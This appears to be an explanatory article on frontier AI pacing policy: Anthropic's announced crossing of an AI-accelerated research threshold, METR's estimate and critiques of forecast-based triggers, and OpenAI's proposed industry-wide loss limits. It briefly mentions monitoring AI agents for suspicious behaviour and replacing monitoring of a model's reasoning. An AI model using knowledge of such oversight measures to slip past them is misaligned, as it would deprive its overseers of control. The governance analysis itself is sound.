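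A trigger also needs a measure that outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three candidates: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have.

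### Anthropic's research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy, which triggered a commitment it had already made. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier rate. AI doing research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

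One good reason to allow expectations is that by the time a new model's test scores show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The observed figures were also close to the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. It considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

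Zinner objects that readers can't judge the decision, because some of the forecasts behind it are secret. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw more of the evidence but could not publish most of what it found informative. A trigger based on expectations relies on the extrapolation that measured triggers are supposed to reduce, and the company bound by the trigger does the extrapolating. This time Anthropic's forecast activated the policy early, but a company that wanted to avoid a threshold could forecast less acceleration. Publishing the forecasts, even after a delay, would let outsiders check them against results.

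Anthropic also has a commercial interest in faster research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as a plan built around self-improving AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI-development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and submit its risk reports to external review. These steps are much less disruptive than halting research, so they would do little harm if the concern proved unfounded. The policy's more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

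### OpenAI's proposed limits on loss

Twelve days after Anthropic's announcement, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on loss and other measures. To go past the first limit, developers might have to reach a safety milestone such as finding a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The proposal doesn't require anyone to predict when a model will reach the limit.

Choosing the limit still requires forecasting what models will be able to do at a given loss. This is harder because the irreducible loss on OpenAI's test is unknown, one of four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. OpenAI's best unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, getting to 0.70 would remove about 14% of the remaining reducible loss. If it is 0.6, the same step would remove about 24%, which might bring a much larger change in ability. If it is 0.71, no model could reach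 a limit of 0.70, so the limit would restrict nothing.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are not very worried about the floor. They see it as a problem for deciding when to slow down, and they think developers should slow down now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. They are more concerned that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a six-month limit would leave a company with methods about 2.4 times as efficient as before. Capability could then jump when the limit ended or if someone stole the methods. They still support the proposal because the benefit of extra time could outweigh the harm of faster growth afterwards, but they would prefer to limit algorithmic research as well.

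Developers could also keep improving their models through reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but the estimate comes from open-weight models, which may not be representative. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a single uncorrected limit would also restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that correcting for the difference was easy.

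Deciding when to lift a limit may be harder than setting one. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. Developers would then have to keep the limit indefinitely or lift it without the evidence they had promised to wait for.
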